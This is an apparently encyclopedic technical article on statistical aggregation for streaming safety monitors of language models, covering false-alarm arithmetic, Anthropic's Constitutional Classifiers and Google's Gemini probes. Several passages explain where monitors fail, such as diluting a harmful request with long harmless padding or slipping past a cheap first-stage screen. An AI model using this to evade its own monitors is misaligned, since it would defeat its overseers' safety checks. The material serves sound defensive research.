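# Sequential hypothesis testing for monitoring streaming language model outputs

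## From token scores to one decision per episode

Sequential hypothesis testing is a statistical method for reaching a decision while data are still arriving. After each observation, the analyst either stops and gives a verdict or waits for more data. Monitoring a language model fits this pattern because the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A safety system that watches the text as it appears must decide after each token whether it has enough evidence to intervene.

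### How a streaming monitor works

A streaming monitor starts with a detector that gives every token a score, where a higher score means more suspicious. One common detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses logistic regressions or small neural networks that read a middle layer's activation vector at each token. The model computes those activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. Other monitors use a verifier, a separate model that scores the output so far, sometimes once per step or per turn.

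The operator needs one decision for the whole episode, which may be a response, a conversation or an agent's run. The operator must also choose where an episode begins and ends, which is difficult for agents. An aggregation rule turns the scores seen so far into one running statistic, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first token where that statistic crosses a threshold. The simplest rule keeps the highest score so far. Others take averages or, as in CUSUM, keep a running sum of evidence that resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) defines the alarm time for all such monitors as the smallest t for which W_t(Z_1, ..., Z_t) > b, where the Z's are the scores, W_t is the running statistic and b is the threshold. Xie considers slower streams, with one score per completed interaction, but the definition applies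 equally well to tokens.

Systems respond to an alarm in different ways. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes inside a live model, gives an example with a threshold of 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025 and generation continued; an insult scored 0.991 and the software aborted the request after one of the 20 allowed tokens. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that surveys how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen their traffic, large providers usually run a lightweight screen on everything and a stronger classifier on whatever the screen flags. Xie's list of possible responses also includes human review and suspending a feature. The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on the response, because a false alarm that only triggers a second check uses some extra computation, while one that stops generation deprives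 the user of a harmless answer.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the detector wrongly flags a benign token with probability p, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first flag. A benign episode of n tokens gets through only if the detector flags none of them. With independent tokens this has probability (1 − p)^n. The episode false-alarm rate, meaning the share of benign episodes in which the monitor raises at least one alarm, is therefore

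1 − (1 − p)^n.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the formula to agent tasks that each have a handful of chances for an alarm. A 5% error rate per chance becomes 40.1% over ten chances and 64.2% over twenty. Token streams have far more chances for an alarm.

| Tokens in a benign episode | Episodes alarmed if p = 0.01 | Episodes alarmed if p = 0.0001 | p needed for a 1% episode rate |
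|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 70% | 1.2% | 0.00008 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | practically all | practically all | 0.00000001 |

If a single flagged token is enough to interrupt an answer, even a detector that is right about 99% of benign tokens will interrupt about 70% of harmless 120-token answers. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) reports roughly this length as typical of answers in a corpus with hand-marked hallucinations, and calculates that keeping false alarms to 1% of documents requires a detector to misfire on only about one token in 10,000. For a false-alarm rate of α per episode of n tokens, the per-token rate must be p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), which is very nearly α/n when α is small.

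For episodes of a million tokens, the per-token false alarm rate must be one in a hundred million. Samples of ordinary size are too small to check this rate by counting flagged tokens, since even several hundred million benign tokens would yield only a few flags. It is easier to count whole episodes, which is also the level at which the decision is made. The operator runs the monitor from beginning to end on each benign episode in a calibration set, which consists of labelled episodes held out for this purpose, and picks the threshold at which the share with any alarm stays within the budget. The result reflects the effect of episode length, provided the calibration episodes are about as long as those in deployment.

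If benign and bad episodes differ in length, the difference can distort the result, sometimes in the monitor's favor. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fall into repetition loops and includes, as a baseline, a monitor that flags tokens at random. Flagging about one token in 10,000 is enough to use up a false alarm budget of 5% of healthy responses. At that rate, the monitor would also flag 29% to 35% of the looping responses, depending on the model. Most healthy responses stopped well before the 4,096-token limit, but the looping ones always reached it, so random flags had more chances to land on them. A monitor tested on short benign episodes and long bad ones can look capable for the same reason.

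### Correlated scores

The formula treats every token as an independent chance of a false flag, which overstates the number of independent chances. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, and some detectors also smooth their scores over time. In one recurrent-network detector that Itkin trained, the scores of adjacent benign tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The integrated autocorrelation time was about 22 tokens, so an average of 22 neighbouring scores is only about as precise as one independent score. Correlated scores make false flags cluster, and ten false flags in the same benign episode count as only one false alarm when errors are counted per episode.

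Gao notes that if every benign token has the same misfire probability p, the false alarm rate for an episode of n tokens lies between p and the smaller of 1 and np, however the flags depend on each other. The rate equals p when the detector flags either every token of a benign episode or none, and it reaches np when no benign episode contains more than one flag. For 1,000 tokens and p = 0.0001, the range is 0.01% to 10%, and independence gives 9.5%. Setting p to α/n therefore keeps the episode rate at or below α under any dependence, but when scores are strongly correlated, the threshold is higher than necessary and the monitor misses bad episodes it could have caught.

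Extreme value theory narrows the range for stationary sequences, those whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. As Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues explain in *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021), the highest of n dependent values often behaves like the highest of nθ independent ones. The extremal index, θ, lies between 0 and 1, and 1/θ is the average size of a cluster of values above a high threshold. The false-alarm formula becomes approximately 1 − (1 − p)^(nθ). In one of their examples, each value is the largest of three successive independent draws, so high values typically arrive in threes and θ is 1/3. With 1,000 tokens and p = 0.0001, that would lower the episode rate from 9.5% to 3.3%.

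Bhattacharya (2015), in *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load*, estimates θ from data for traffic on a highway bridge, where assuming independence overstates the largest load the bridge must bear. The method puts two high readings in the same cluster if they are fewer than r readings apart, then divides the number of clusters by the number of high readings. The same method would work on benign token scores, although the estimate depends on r and possibly on the threshold.

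Cluster sizes have to be counted because the correlation between neighbouring scores doesn't determine them. Itkin's 22 tokens, for instance, can't be used as a cluster size. Buriticá and colleagues note that for normally distributed sequences whose correlations fade quickly enough, θ equals 1 in the limit of very high thresholds, meaning that extremes eventually stop clustering however similar the neighbours are. With heavy tails, extremes can keep clustering. In a simple autoregressive process, where each value is 0.94 times the previous one plus noise from a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, the paper's formula gives θ = 1 − 0.94^4, or about 0.22, and clusters of four or five. So two detectors with the same correlation between neighbours can differ several-fold in their effective number of chances.

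### Episode rate and average run length

Much of the statistical literature measures false alarms by average run length (ARL) rather than per episode. ARL is the mean number of benign observations between the start of monitoring and a false alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces the first minimax theory of change detection to his 1971 paper, which required the ARL to be at least some number γ and looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case delay. ARL suits a production line or a sensor that runs indefinitely. To estimate it for text, Itkin joins all the hallucination-free answers end to end and divides the number of tokens by the number of distinct alarms, resetting the detector after each alarm. Because the answers are joined, the estimate can exceed the length of any single answer.

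For an operator who answers for episodes, the two measures need a conversion. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, prove that for a class of running statistics that includes CUSUM, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential when the threshold is high. The intuition is that the statistic keeps falling back to low values, and each return amounts to a new start with the same small chance of crossing. The chance of a false alarm within n benign tokens is then about 1 − (1 − 1/ARL)^n, which is close to

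1 − exp(−n/ARL).

In their simulations, with 100,000 runs per threshold, the approximation was already very good for CUSUM at an ARL of about 120.

An episode as long as the ARL thus has a 63% chance of a false alarm. Itkin's main comparison uses an ARL of 100 and correctly describes it as a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per token, but over a 120-token answer the chance of a false alarm is about 70%. A reported "1% false-alarm rate" therefore means very different things per token and per episode. Pollak and Tartakovsky remark that practical applications usually work with an ARL of 300 or more, and even 300 would mean a false alarm on a third of 120-token answers. A 1% episode rate needs an ARL of about 100 times the episode's length: 12,000 for 120 tokens, 100,000 for 1,000 tokens and 100 million for a million.

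The conversion is limited because it relies on a statistic that keeps returning to its starting region, and the simulations used independent observations. The conversion does not suit the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which adds up the log-likelihood ratio from the start of the episode without resetting. This ratio is the log of how many times more probable the scores are under bad behaviour than under benign behaviour. In a benign episode, the sum tends to drift further from the alarm boundary, so the risk of a false alarm shrinks as the episode goes on, whereas the exponential formula assumes a constant risk.

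### Power, delay and AUROC

A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, so an evaluation also has to measure how well the monitor detects failures. Power is the share of bad episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm. Detection delay is the number of tokens between the onset, the first token of the failure, and the alarm. Statisticians usually average the delay over the cases where the alarm comes after the onset. This average can be short because the monitor catches only obvious failures, so it should be reported alongside power. Lowering the threshold catches more failures and raises alarms earlier, but it also causes false alarms in more benign episodes. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats the tradeoff between delay and false alarms as the central problem in designing change-detection procedures.

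Papers on detectors more often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. It is also the area under a curve that plots the share of bad items flagged against the share of benign items flagged as the threshold falls. Because the area covers every threshold, an operator cannot use it to choose one. A token-level AUROC also does not depend on how many tokens an episode contains, although the table above shows that episode length alone can raise the false-alarm rate from tolerable to unacceptable.

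Operators also use only a tiny part of the ROC curve. With a 1% false-alarm budget, 1,000 independent tokens and an alarm at the first flag, the monitor must work at a per-token false-alarm rate of p = 0.00001. Whether it catches everything or nothing at or below that rate changes its AUROC by at most 0.00001. Computing the AUROC on whole episodes avoids the mismatch of units, but the result can still mislead. The random flags of De Negri and colleagues reach an episode-level AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 through length alone. In Gao's tests on attacked software agents, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 bad cases once its threshold met a 5% false-alarm budget.

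### A toy stream for comparing rules

An artificial example lets us compare aggregation rules without the peculiarities of any one detector. Each episode has 1,000 tokens with independent scores. In a benign episode, every score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator accepts alarms on 1% of benign episodes.

Bad episodes come in two kinds. In one, 50 consecutive tokens have scores with mean 1, as might happen when a model drifts into a harmful explanation that looks only mildly suspicious at any point. In the other, a single token has a score with mean 6, as when one phrase reveals the harm. The standard deviation is always 1, all other tokens look benign, and the operator does not know where the bad part is.

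A single token from the weak stretch outscores a random benign token with probability 0.76, while the strong token does so with probability 0.99999. Yet the weak stretch adds 50 points to the episode's total score, and the strong token adds only 6.

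## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: stopping at the highest token score

The simplest aggregation rule raises an alarm as soon as one token's score crosses a threshold. Anthropic built its first streaming output monitor around this rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output, that guard a model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models generate the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The main threat is the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field.

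### A forecast at every token

The output classifier is a language model with an extra linear layer that turns its internal state at each token t into a score s_t, the estimated probability that the complete reply is harmful given its first t tokens. For example, a score of 0.6 at token 20 means an estimated 60% chance that the complete reply, which may run to 600 tokens, is harmful. The system stops the stream when s_t exceeds a threshold b.

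The system can't take back a stop, so later scores have no effect on the decision. What matters at token t is only the highest score so far,

M_t = max(s_1, ..., s_t),

and the system has stopped by token t exactly when M_t > b. Halting at the first crossing and thresholding the running maximum are the same rule. It needs almost no memory, since M_t is just the larger of M_(t−1) and s_t.

Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds based on performance over whole exchanges. They tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that blocked the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5% more multi-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, than the unguarded model did.

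The choice of threshold mattered a great deal. Red-teamers (people paid to try to break the system) found no universal jailbreak for an early prototype in more than 3,000 estimated hours, but the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with more training data and new thresholds, cut the success rate of automated jailbreak tests from 86% to under 5%. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 production conversations. This increase represents only 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

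The training labels apply to whole replies and don't mark where harmful content begins, so Sharma and colleagues could not measure detection delay in tokens. Instead, they cut each blocked reply where the score first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge whether the text already released was harmful. The stop came too late in 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts (1.17%). Delivery can add further delay, as when a software error during the red-teaming let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

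### Training for the maximum

The obvious way to train such a classifier, comparing every token's score with the final label, keeps training stable but doesn't match how the system uses the scores. The usual penalty for a token with score s is −ln(s) if the reply is harmful and −ln(1 − s) if it is harmless, summed over tokens. Training is stable because the model gets a separate correction from every token. The mismatch shows up in a harmless reply with scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, where the summed penalty is 0.11 + 1.20 + 0.22 = 1.53. The loss counts the low third score as a partial recovery, but with a threshold of 0.6, the system would have stopped the reply at the second token and the user would never have seen the third.

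The alternative is to apply the penalty to the running maximum. The three values become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, and the penalty rises to 2.51, because the spike counts again at every later token. In a harmful reply with the same scores, the fall to 0.2 no longer adds to the penalty, since the stream would already have stopped. Sharma and colleagues found that this cumulative-maximum loss improved performance. It also made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives corrections.

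Their solution was to move gradually from one loss to the other. During training the prediction at token t is

(1 − ω) · s_t + ω · M_t,

where ω starts at 0 and rises linearly to 1 by three-quarters of the way through. Early on, every token contributes to learning. By the last quarter, the classifier trains on the statistic that will stop the stream. A separate term in the loss rewards ordinary next-token prediction throughout, as a safeguard against overfitting.

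### The maximum on the toy stream

In the toy stream from the previous section, a benign episode has 1,000 independent scores from a standard normal distribution. The highest score stays below b with probability Φ(b)^1000, where Φ(b) is the chance that one score is below b. Setting this probability to 0.99 gives Φ(b) ≈ 0.99999 and a threshold of about 4.26.

The single strong token's score has a mean of 6, so it crosses the threshold with probability Φ(6 − 4.26), or about 96%. Each token's score in the weak passage has a mean of 1 and must land 3.26 standard deviations above that mean to cross, which happens with probability 0.00055. The chance that at least one of the 50 tokens crosses is 1 − (1 − 0.00055)^50, or about 3%. Even if the weak signal filled all 1,000 tokens, the maximum score would cross the threshold only 42% of the time.

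Longer episodes reduce the maximum rule's detection rate surprisingly little when the failure is a strong spike. With 10,000 tokens, the threshold rises to 4.75, and the rule still catches the strong token 89% of the time. With a million tokens, the threshold rises to 5.61, and the rule catches it 65% of the time. Normal distributions have thin tails, so a small increase in the threshold offsets a large increase in the number of chances for a false alarm. A detector whose benign scores have heavier tails would need a much larger increase in the threshold.

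The toy stream understates how well the maximum would work with a real classifier. Each toy score carries evidence from only one token, whereas the 2025 classifier bases each score on all the text so far. It can therefore accumulate weak evidence internally, and its forecast can rise over a passage in which no single sentence looks alarming. If the classifier does this well, the maximum is a reasonable choice. With a simpler detector, the aggregation rule has to do more of the accumulation.

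### Requiring more than one high score

Stopping at the highest token score also lets one erratic score end a harmless reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight output monitor that addresses this with two thresholds. It raises an alarm if one token's probability of harm reaches 0.975, or if two consecutive tokens both reach 0.70. Because one token is enough to trigger the higher threshold, the monitor can still stop very short harmful replies. A rule that requires a long run of high scores can't react to a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Lenin and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks hide this weakness because they contain few short harmful answers.

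Smoothing is a more general remedy. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested probes as cheap substitutes for separate classifiers. Their probes scored prompts instead of replies, but the problem of turning many token scores into one decision was the same. Averaging over the whole prompt worked poorly on long inputs, where the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text. An exponential moving average (EMA) did better. It updates at every token by

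E_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · E_(t−1), starting from E_0 = 0,

and the prompt's final score is the highest value that E_t reaches. With α = 0.5, the setting that worked best in preliminary tests, the newest score has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

Suppose ordinary tokens score 0.02 and the alarm threshold is 0.7. A single token at 0.98 raises the average to 0.50, which is too low to trigger the alarm, and the next ordinary token lowers it to 0.26. Three consecutive tokens at 0.98 raise the average to 0.50, 0.74 and 0.86, so the second one triggers the alarm.

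Cunningham and colleagues found that the EMA probe performed between classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model, while adding almost no compute itself. The same probe with a plain average did worse than the smallest classifier they tested. They compared detectors by the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, using a logarithmic scale that emphasises the lowest rates.

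On the toy stream, an EMA with α = 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of benign scores from 1 to 0.58 and lowers the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate to 2.46. The table compares the EMA with the plain maximum and with a two-threshold rule like that of Lenin and colleagues. In the two-threshold rule, each threshold gets half the false-alarm budget.

| Rule, at a 1% episode false-alarm rate | Catches the strong token | Catches the weak 50-token passage |
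|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 96% | 3% |
| One very high score or two fairly high in a row | 94% | 6% |
| Highest value of an EMA with α = 0.5 | 82% | about 20% |

These figures count only alarms that the bad tokens cause. Requiring two high scores in a row lowers detection of the spike only slightly, but it also helps little on the passage, because a mild shift rarely produces two unusually high scores next to each other. The EMA detects the spike less often than the two-in-a-row rule and the passage more often, but it discounts old scores too quickly to make full use of 50 tokens of evidence.

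### Averaging over sixteen tokens

In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers presented a second generation, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose final form uses a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. They smooth the probe's logits. A logit z is the logarithm of the odds, so that s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and z = 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. During training, the smoothed logit at token t is the average of the latest M:

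z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + ... + z_(t−M+1)) / M, with M = 16.

A single token with a logit of +8 has an estimated 99.97% probability of being harmful, but averaging it with 15 ordinary tokens at −4 (1.8%) gives (15 × (−4) + 8)/16 = −3.25, or only 3.7%. Sixteen consecutive tokens at +2 (88%) keep an average of +2. In the toy stream, averaging over 16 tokens reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.25. The strong token then raises the average by 0.375, or 1.5 standard deviations, while the weak passage raises it by 1, or four standard deviations.

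When the probe runs on live text, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the sliding average because it stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. For independent scores, an EMA with α = 2/(M + 1), about 0.118 for M = 16, is as noisy as a 16-token average. But it gives the newest score almost twice the weight, so it damps an isolated spike less.

### The softmax-weighted loss

Labelling whole replies causes a further problem, which smoothing doesn't solve. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, the harmful reply is labelled 1 and the other 0, so an ordinary per-token loss pulls the forecast for the shared opening towards 0.5. That forecast is sensible if both continuations are equally common, but for a monitor that stops the stream at a high score, it needlessly raises the scores of harmless text. The cumulative maximum has the same problem because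 it still penalises low scores before the harm appears.

The second-generation probe therefore gives each token's penalty a weight,

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k/τ),

and minimises the weighted sum of penalties. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest smoothed logits. A very large τ would weight all tokens equally, and a very small one would leave only the maximum.

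For example, if three tokens have smoothed logits of −4, −4 and +2, the third receives 99.5% of the weight. If the reply is harmful, the weighted penalty is 0.15, compared with 2.72 for a plain average, because the low scores on the harmless opening hardly count. If the reply is harmless, the weighted penalty is 2.12, compared with 0.72 for a plain average, because nearly all of it comes from the token that would have caused a false alarm. The loss therefore depends mainly on the highest scores, as the cumulative maximum does, but other tokens that score nearly as high still receive some correction.

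The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat exchanges. The probe without smoothing or weighting missed the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best, outperforming both the cumulative-maximum loss and the gradual version from 2025. Performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and worsened with much longer windows. The best probe, which used all of the model's layers, missed about 1.4% of the attacks. That nearly matched a separate classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. The attacks were recorded and had been aimed at other systems, so the test doesn't show how well each design would hold up against someone trying to defeat it.

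Better labels can also solve the problem of the shared opening. Lenin and colleagues mark where the harm begins in each unsafe training reply, label the tokens before that point as safe, and give extra weight to the 16 tokens on either side of it. Their first training set still failed because 98% of its unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the monitor learned to judge the user's prompt and ignore the reply. Given a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. A second round of training used matched pairs in which about half of the unsafe replies turned harmful partway through. This raised the average F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false flags) on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

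### Using a second stage to loosen the first threshold

Anthropic's newer system also changes what an alarm does. When the probe's score crosses its threshold, the system calls a stronger classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The final score is a weighted average of the two logits, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can raise more false alarms because users don't notice an escalation that ends in approval.

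The share of traffic refused is the share escalated multiplied by the share of escalated traffic that the second stage refuses. In a trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the complete system refused 0.05% of queries, so the second stage approved roughly 99 of every 100 escalated cases. The average compute per exchange is C_1 + f · C_2, where C_1 and C_2 are the compute used by the two stages and f is the share escalated. A probe makes C_1 almost zero.

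In the toy stream, letting the first stage escalate 5.5% of benign episodes lowers the threshold for the highest score from 4.26 to 3.86. The first stage then passes on 98% of episodes with the strong token, up from 96%, and 10% of those with the weak passage, up from 3%. Even a perfect second stage would miss the other 90% of episodes with the weak passage, because they never reach it. With the EMA from the table above, the first stage passes on a little under half of them at the same escalation rate. Smoothing and a looser threshold are therefore more effective together than either is alone.

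Cunningham and colleagues found that a two-stage system could slightly outperform its stronger stage alone. Their explanation is that the stages make different mistakes, so the weaker one screens out some cases that the stronger one would have wrongly flagged. They also warn that the result may not hold against attackers, who can avoid the stronger, more compute-intensive stage just by getting past the weaker one.

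### Two sets of published figures

The second-generation work has two abstracts, which describe successive systems, the last two in this table. The abstract of the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 5.4-fold reduction in computation, a refusal rate of 0.036% and red-teaming with more than 560,000 queries. The other abstract reports a 40-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Both reductions are relative to the "exchange classifier", a single large classifier that reads every reply together with its prompt.

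| System | Compute cost, with the earlier design at 100 | Queries refused in production | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

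Dividing 150 by 27.8 gives the 5.4-fold reduction, and dividing it by 3.5 gives about 43, rounded to 40 in the second abstract. Adding the probe cut the system's compute to about an eighth and raised refusals slightly. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The improvement looks smaller in the table, about a third, because the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries when the researchers rebuilt it and ran it on production traffic. The 2025 figure also came from a sample of conversations, while the newer ones count queries. At 0.05% per query, up to 1% of conversations with 20 queries could contain a refusal.

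Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack succeeded on all eight. One vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and a standard 95% interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries includes the rates of all the other systems in the table. The evidence that the final system uses much less compute is therefore far stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

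### Production screening in late 2026

*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a technical report on a chip design, summarises as background how other laboratories screen their traffic. OpenAI's check for biological misuse has two stages: a fast classifier identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. Google DeepMind also uses two stages, a probe followed by a language model. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to misaligned behaviour whenever the deployed model uses tools. Some systems check text in blocks to save computation. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for instance, checks 200 tokens at a time by default. Checking less often leaves fewer chances for a false alarm, but the user either waits for each block or sees it before the check is complete.

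A false alarm no longer has to end in a refusal. With Claude Fable 5, a classifier alarm sent the request to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even a rate close to that limit would be very high if each alarm caused a refusal. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions from reaching the stronger model. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution to permit more benign uses and retrained the classifier on new data, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

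## Google's Gemini probes: averages, maxima and windows over long inputs

Smoothing over 16 tokens worked well on exchanges of ordinary length, but prompts to current models can run to a million tokens. At that length, whether a monitor works at all can depend on the choice between an average and a maximum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind released in January 2026, directly tests that choice. Its probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google has since put into production.

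These probes score the user's input, not the model's output. The researchers leave outputs to future work and did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a reply. The aggregation problem is the same as for outputs, because the operator must still turn n token scores into one decision. Because a prompt is complete before the model starts to answer, the monitor can combine all the scores at once and detection delay doesn't arise. A maximum gives the same decision whether the monitor checks it after every token or only at the end, but an average can be above the threshold at token 20 and far below it at token 2,000.

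### Four aggregation rules

The simplest probe multiplies the activation vector x_j at each token j by a learned weight vector w, which gives a token score, and takes the mean:

f_mean = (1/n) · Σ_j w·x_j.

The other probes first pass each activation vector through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector y_j. An attention probe then computes two numbers for every token. The value v·y_j measures how suspicious the token is, and q·y_j sets how much the token counts in the average:

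f_attention = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j).

Such a probe usually has several "heads", each with its own q and v, and adds up their results. MultiMax, one of Google's new designs, drops the weights and keeps only the highest value that each head h finds anywhere in the text:

f_MultiMax = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

With one head this is the ordinary maximum, but with ten heads the maxima can come from ten different tokens, so moderately suspicious phrases in separate places can add up to a high score.

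The fourth rule, the max of rolling means, lies between an average and a maximum. It applies the attention formula inside every window of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

f_rolling = max_t [ Σ_(j=t−w+1..t) exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_(j=t−w+1..t) exp(q·y_j) ].

Google's researchers used ten heads and windows of ten tokens.

All four rules could run on a live stream. The mean needs a running sum and a count, MultiMax needs one number per head, and the rolling rule needs to store the last ten tokens. With attention, every new token changes all the weights, but the researchers point out that a probe can avoid recomputing them by keeping the numerator and the denominator as two running sums.

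### How a long average hides a short passage

Suppose a harmful passage of m tokens raises each of its scores by δ in a text of n tokens. It raises the mean by only mδ/n. Averaging also reduces the noise, but more slowly: if the scores are independent with standard deviation σ, their mean has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Measured in standard deviations, the passage therefore shifts the mean by

mδ / (σ√n).

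The signal from a passage of fixed length shrinks as the text around it grows. An attacker who surrounds a request with 100 times as much harmless text cuts the signal to a tenth.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) contains an unusually clear example of this dilution. Its probes compare a model's activations on the same claim followed by "Yes" and by "No". Each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the two sets differ only at the last token, and averaging over L tokens divides that difference by L. Longer claims therefore get smaller scores whether or not they are true. Using only the last token raised the AUROC of one type of probe by 0.022, with the largest gain on a dataset of long claims, and left another type unchanged.

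Attention weights protect against dilution only up to a point. If one token's q·y is higher than everyone else's by a, its share of the total weight is

e^a / (e^a + n − 1).

With a = 10, the token receives 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, 69% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of a million. Training on short prompts does not require a probe to learn the larger gap needed for long texts.

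Attention can also cause too many false alarms on long benign inputs. The weights always sum to one, so even in a harmless text the tokens that look most relevant to an attack receive the most weight. A longer text has more chances to contain a token that scores high on both relevance and suspicion. If that token's relevance score is far enough above the others, it dominates the average, which then behaves like a maximum. Google's researchers cite these false alarms as their reason for replacing the softmax, the exponential weighting in the attention formula, with a maximum.

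In the paper's measurements, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long benign prompts but missed 88% of long attacks, because averaging diluted the signal. Switching to a maximum could not have fixed overtriggering by itself either. A maximum is never lower than a weighted average of the same values, so at a fixed threshold the switch can't reduce the number of alarms.

### Training on short prompts, testing on long ones

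The main experiment in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests whether a probe trained on short prompts still works on very long ones. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. For the long benign test, the researchers added related open-source repositories to real coding queries, bringing the average prompt length above 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

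The researchers also chose each threshold on short prompts, by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the same short prompts.

| Rule | False alarms on long benign prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
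| Mean | 0.5% (0.2–1.3) | 99.1% (96.9–99.8) |
| Highest value of an exponential moving average | 13.5% (11.4–16.1) | 1.7% (0.7–4.4) |
| Attention | 0.0% (0–0.5) | 87.9% (83.0–91.5) |
| MultiMax | 7.8% (6.1–9.8) | 0.4% (0.1–2.4) |
| Max of rolling means, with attention | 1.2% (0.7–2.3) | 3.0% (1.5–6.1) |

The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from 812 benign prompts and an assumed 231 long attacks. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks, but the miss rates in the table are all multiples of 1/231.

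The first two rows nearly isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, because the moving-average probe is a mean probe with a different final step. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, while the moving-average probe raised false alarms on about one in seven long benign prompts. On short attacks, where averaging dilutes the signal little, the two probes missed similar shares, 14% and 11%. When the researchers switched an already trained attention probe to taking the maximum, misses on long attacks fell from 88% to zero, but false alarms rose from zero to 44%.

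Those false alarms occur because a threshold that suits the highest of a few thousand scores is too low for the highest of 900,000. MultiMax flagged 0.3% of short benign prompts and 7.8% of long ones, the rate expected if each long prompt were about 27 independent short prompts joined together. A version with 20 heads flagged 1.1% of the short prompts and 82% of the long ones, equivalent to joining about 150 short prompts. An operator could instead set the threshold on long benign prompts and accept more misses. The published error rates aren't enough to calculate how many more, so the table compares the rules at thresholds set on short prompts, not the best each rule could do.

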